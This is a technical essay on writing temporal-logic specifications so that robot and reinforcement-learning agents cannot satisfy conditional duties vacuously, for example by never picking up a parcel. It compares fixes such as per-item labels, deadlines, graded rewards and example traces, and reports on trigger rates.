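A robot that never starts a fire gives us no evidence of whether it would put one out. The duty to put out a fire it has started is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only after the agent has violated another duty. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) checks such an obligation by forcing the agent into the state where it has violated the first duty and verifying its behaviour from there.

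### Requiring the trigger

When the designer does want the trigger, the smallest change is to require it once:

$$G(\text{pickup} \to F\,\text{deliver}) \;\wedge\; G\,\neg\text{collision} \;\wedge\; F\,\text{pickup}$$

A courier that stays parked now fails the specification. But the run {}, {pickup}, {}, {deliver}, {}, … passes however many parcels are left in the mail room, so a single pickup is enough to meet the new clause. As with F deliver, if there is any risk of a collision, the safest choice is to stop after that one delivery. On a day without post, no behaviour can satisfy the clause.

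The formula F(pickup ∧ F deliver) requires a pickup followed by a delivery, but only once. A courier could satisfy it by delivering its first parcel and then losing all the others, so the designer has to keep the response formula as well. The tasks in the user study by Dokhanchi and colleagues include both forms. One task says that *if* a vehicle's speed goes over 80, its engine speed should then stay above 4,000 for 30 seconds. Another says that the vehicle's speed *should* go over 80 at some point, and that its engine speed should then stay above 4,000 for 30 seconds.

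F pickup is an instance of Visit, a published pattern that requires the robot to reach each place on a list at least once. Visit is the simplest of 22 patterns in a catalogue by Menghi and colleagues, who collected 245 mission requirements from robotics papers and turned the recurring ones into patterns, each with a formula to copy. Their catalogue builds on earlier ones for software verification.

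They also matched the catalogue against 1,216 formulas from existing robot applications. About 800 were simple rules for reacting to a stimulus at once or soon after, and 52 were simple visits. Conditional duties are therefore common in robot specifications, but these counts don't show how many applications lack an unconditional goal, because one application can contain many formulas.

A stronger clause, G F pickup, requires the trigger to occur infinitely often. This is the Patrolling pattern in the catalogue, and it suits robots whose work never ends. *Hybrid Control from Scratch* (2020) uses it for a surveillance robot, together with forbidden regions and a rule for raising an alert. Patrolling keeps the robot moving, so the robot can't satisfy the other two rules by standing still.

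G F pickup rules out stopping after one parcel, but it still lets the courier deliver a parcel, take it back and deliver it again forever. It also requires an endless supply of post. Like G F deliver, it leaves the courier no chance of success if each delivery carries a fixed risk of collision. On a finite trace, G F pickup requires a pickup at the last step, so the response formula requires a delivery at that same step, which is probably impossible.

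### Stating the goal itself

The designer wants parcels to reach their recipients. F deliver requires delivery unconditionally, but a single delivery satisfies it. An unconditional goal also doesn't guarantee that the agent will exercise its other duties. The FrozenLake agents, for example, avoided the reset duty.

A better approach is to find a trigger that the robot doesn't control. Let waiting be true whenever there is a parcel in the mail room, and add

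$$G(\text{waiting} \to F\,\text{pickup})$$

The parked courier rightly passes on a day without post but fails on a day with forty parcels. The courier that delivers one parcel and stops also fails that day, because parcels are still waiting.

There is still a gap in the original response formula. The courier could collect all forty parcels, throw thirty-nine down a stairwell and deliver the last one. That delivery comes after every pickup, so it satisfies all forty duties. The designer can prevent this by giving each parcel i its own labels:

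$$G(\text{waiting}_i \to F\,\text{deliver}_i)$$

This states the goal directly, and the robot can't avoid the trigger by staying at the dock. But the specification requires a way to track individual parcels. If parcels can arrive and leave in any order, an automaton for finite runs may need to distinguish 2⁴⁰ combinations of pending deliveries. A robot that can block the mail-room door may still prevent parcels from arriving.

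### Deadlines and counts

"Eventually" places no limit on how long the courier can carry a parcel around. A deadline does:

G(pickup → F[0,10] deliver)

A delivery deadline that starts at pickup excludes endless delay, but it still allows the courier to stay at the dock and can make doing so more attractive. Suppose the courier meets the deadline on 80% of the runs where it picks up a parcel. It then satisfies the specification with probability 0.8 if it picks one up and with probability 1 if it stays at the dock. Starting the clock when the parcel arrives, as in G(waitingᵢ → F[0,60] deliverᵢ), avoids this problem because the courier can't prevent the clock from starting. If the deadline is too short, a good courier delayed by a crowded corridor will still violate the specification.

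A count requires a minimum amount of work. For at least three deliveries, the formula from the catalogue becomes

$$F\big(\text{deliver} \wedge X F(\text{deliver} \wedge X F\,\text{deliver})\big)$$

This counts steps rather than separate events, so if deliver stays true while the robot stands at somebody's desk, three steps there are enough. Menghi and colleagues deal with a similar problem in a variation of one of their patrolling patterns. They use the condition l ∧ X ¬l, which is true only at the last step before the robot leaves location l, so that one long stay counts once. The courier's designer could likewise count deliver ∧ X ¬deliver.

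The table compares clauses that the designer might add to the original specification. All traces are infinite and free of collisions, and each delivery makes deliver true for one step. Forty parcels are waiting, except in the last column, where the robot stays at the dock because there is no post.

| Added clause | Parks | Delivers one, then stops | Collects forty, delivers only the last | Delivers all forty | No post |
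|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| F pickup | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| G F pickup | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| G(waiting → F pickup) | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| G(waitingᵢ → F deliverᵢ) for every parcel | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| At least three deliveries | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |

Only the clause with a label for each parcel gives the result the designer wants in every column. Even with that clause, if each delivery has a 5% chance of a collision, the courier succeeds in emptying the mail room only about 13% of the time. If the specification requires three deliveries instead, the courier can succeed about 86% of the time but has no reason to make a fourth.

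### Ranking the outcomes

Instead of adding a clause that must hold, the designer can give a higher reward when the robot exercises its duty. Suppose a run earns 1 if the courier picks up a parcel and satisfies the original specification, r if it satisfies the specification without a pickup, and 0 if it violates the specification. If a delivery succeeds with probability c, the courier prefers to make it when

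$$c > r$$

The number r is therefore the lowest chance of success at which the designer wants the robot to attempt the task. Setting r to 1 restores the original objective, and setting it to 0 has the same effect as adding F pickup. With r = 0.9, a robot with a 95% chance of success attempts the task, and one with an 80% chance stays at the dock. On a day without post, every policy that avoids collisions earns r, so the robot isn't penalised for having nothing to do.

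A strict ranking would put the chance of a successful delivery first. A courier with a 1% chance of crossing the corridors without hitting anybody would then set out, because parking gives it no chance of a successful delivery. When bystanders bear the risk, the designer should use a graded reward instead. The three-level reward still allows the token pickup, since one delivery already earns the full reward. Rewarding each parcel delivered would avoid this, but the designer would then have to decide how many deliveries are worth a collision.

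Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead put the mission in the reward and use logic only for what the drone must avoid. Their drone has to carry biohazardous material across a city to a hospital while avoiding a playground. The reward gives 10 points for being at the hospital and takes away 1 everywhere else. The logical obligation requires the drone to avoid the playground with at least a chosen probability. Avoiding it with certainty might be impossible, because each move has a 30% chance of taking the drone in an unintended direction.

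A drone that stayed in a distant corner might meet the obligation, but it would lose a point at every step. The method starts from the policy with the highest reward and changes it until it meets the obligation. The designer can leave the intended work out of the formula if she chooses rewards that make it worthwhile.

### Counting only the runs with a trigger

The designer could also judge the courier only on the runs where it picked something up:

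$$\Pr\big(\tau \models \varphi \mid \text{the trigger occurs on } \tau\big)$$

Here τ is the trace of a run and φ is the original specification. A parked courier gets no score, because it has no such runs. The score is useful for measuring how well a robot performs its task, but it is a poor training objective, because a robot can raise it by choosing easy cases. Suppose the corridors are empty on one day in a hundred. A courier that works only on those days scores 1, while one that works every day with a 5% risk of collision on each run scores 0.95. To train on this score, the designer would also have to set a minimum for how often the robot works.

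### Training the response

Some measures change the episodes and leave the formula as it is. If some episodes start with the courier already holding a parcel, the courier practises delivering but still has no reason to enter the mail room in ordinary episodes. If half the episodes start at the dock and half with a parcel, the best policy may be for the courier to deliver every parcel it starts with and never collect another.

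That combination is ideal when the trigger is unwanted. A robot trained partly in rooms that are already on fire can learn to use the extinguisher, and it learns from its other episodes not to start fires.

When the designer wants the triggering event to occur, she can let the environment control it. In a hospital scenario from Menghi and colleagues, one robot loads supplies onto another, which then takes them to a nurse. If the delivery requirement takes effect when the first robot loads the supplies, the second can't avoid it by not picking them up. Training should also vary what the robot has to carry and when, because training on one kind of request may not prepare it for others.

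### Giving examples

More precise formulas are harder to write. Menghi and colleagues give the example of a robot that must visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), but this also accepts a robot that visits the office first, then the kitchen, then the office again. A further clause, (¬office) U kitchen, rules out the early visit.

It isn't even obvious which pattern fits a requirement. Two of the researchers independently matched 436 written requirements to the catalogue. They could not express 66, found 102 ambiguous, and chose the same patterns for only 112 of the other 268. In the user study by Dokhanchi and colleagues, the debugging tool examined 87 formulas that participants had written with a graphical editor and found 19 to be impossible to satisfy, always true, redundant or vacuous.

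Examples can be easier to write than clauses. In *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints*, Balachander, Filiot and Raskin (2023) let the user supply a formula and a few short traces that the controller must reproduce. They use the specification of the two-client arbiter. Given only this specification, three synthesis tools all returned the controller that alternates grants and ignores requests. Adding clauses to prevent unrequested grants gave a better controller, but it had nine states, more than the task needs.

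They replaced those clauses with two traces. In the first, neither client requests or gets the bus at the first step, which is enough to rule out the alternating arbiter. Each client then requests the bus in turn and gets it. In the second, both clients request the bus at once, and the arbiter serves one after the other. From the original formula and these traces, their algorithm produced an arbiter like the one they would have written by hand.

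The algorithm first extends the decisions in the examples to similar situations, checking that a controller can still satisfy the formula. It then fills in the remaining decisions. Adding the examples to the formula often produces a more complex controller that reproduces them without generalising. In the worst case, the algorithm takes doubly exponential time, as ordinary LTL synthesis does. The extra work for the examples is polynomial in their size and in the size of a representation that the synthesis tool already computes.

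Balachander and colleagues prove that for any controller that satisfies the formula, a fairly small set of examples leads the algorithm to that controller, though the user still has to find those examples. A trace in which the courier delivers two parcels prevents it from parking on that day, but on other days the controller is only guaranteed to satisfy the formula. Non-vacuous synthesis, by contrast, derives its witness conditions from the formula, so it can't express a preference that the formula doesn't mention.

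### Reporting whether the duty arose

A success rate should come with the number of runs that tested each duty. The trigger check by Dokhanchi and colleagues can supply that number. For a courier that works on half its runs, with one delivery and a 5% risk of collision on each of those, a report could give three numbers:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Runs that satisfy the specification | 97.5% |
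| Runs with a pickup | 50% |
| Success rate on runs with a pickup | 95% |

The second number matters because a small sample can succeed every time even when the failure rate is high. In one of their transmission tests, only 11 of 2,000 runs reached the trigger. If 11 independent runs all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 24% at the 95% confidence level. If all 2,000 had reached the trigger and succeeded, the limit would be about 0.15%. The runs in that test came from a search and were not independent, so these limits only illustrate how much the total number of runs can overstate the evidence.

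When a trigger is unwanted, it is good if few runs trigger the clause, but separate tests then have to measure the response. Bacchiani recommends tests that force the trigger whenever a clause has a high vacuity score. If the environment determines a clause's role, he advises engineers to document this and not credit the training. His exact calculations work only for small environments, but he notes that engineers can estimate the satisfaction probability and the vacuity score from sampled runs in larger ones.

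### Does requiring the trigger change what agents learn?

In his FrozenLake environment, Bacchiani used the sparse acceptance reward to train 50 agents on each of two objectives. One required the agent to visit the act square, and the other forbade it. An agent could satisfy either objective with certainty, and both allowed the same task return. All 100 agents learned to satisfy the objective they were trained on.

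He also compared how often the two groups occupied each state, using the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is close to zero when two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The value was 0.618, against a threshold of 0.026 for differences due to random seeds alone (p = 0.0005). Some difference was inevitable once both groups had succeeded, because one had to visit a square that the other had to avoid. Every agent in the first group visited act, which is more informative because about 44 of 50 agents with the same kind of reward avoided it when the formula left that choice open.

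The experiment compares requiring the trigger with forbidding it, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adding F act to the original formula. Bacchiani also doesn't report whether the agents that visited act went on to visit reset. One visit was enough, so the experiment couldn't distinguish token compliance from sustained work. Visiting act also carried no risk and didn't reduce the task reward, unlike the courier's deliveries. An agent that must risk failure or find a much longer route may be harder to train. The experiment doesn't test counts, deadlines or graded rewards.
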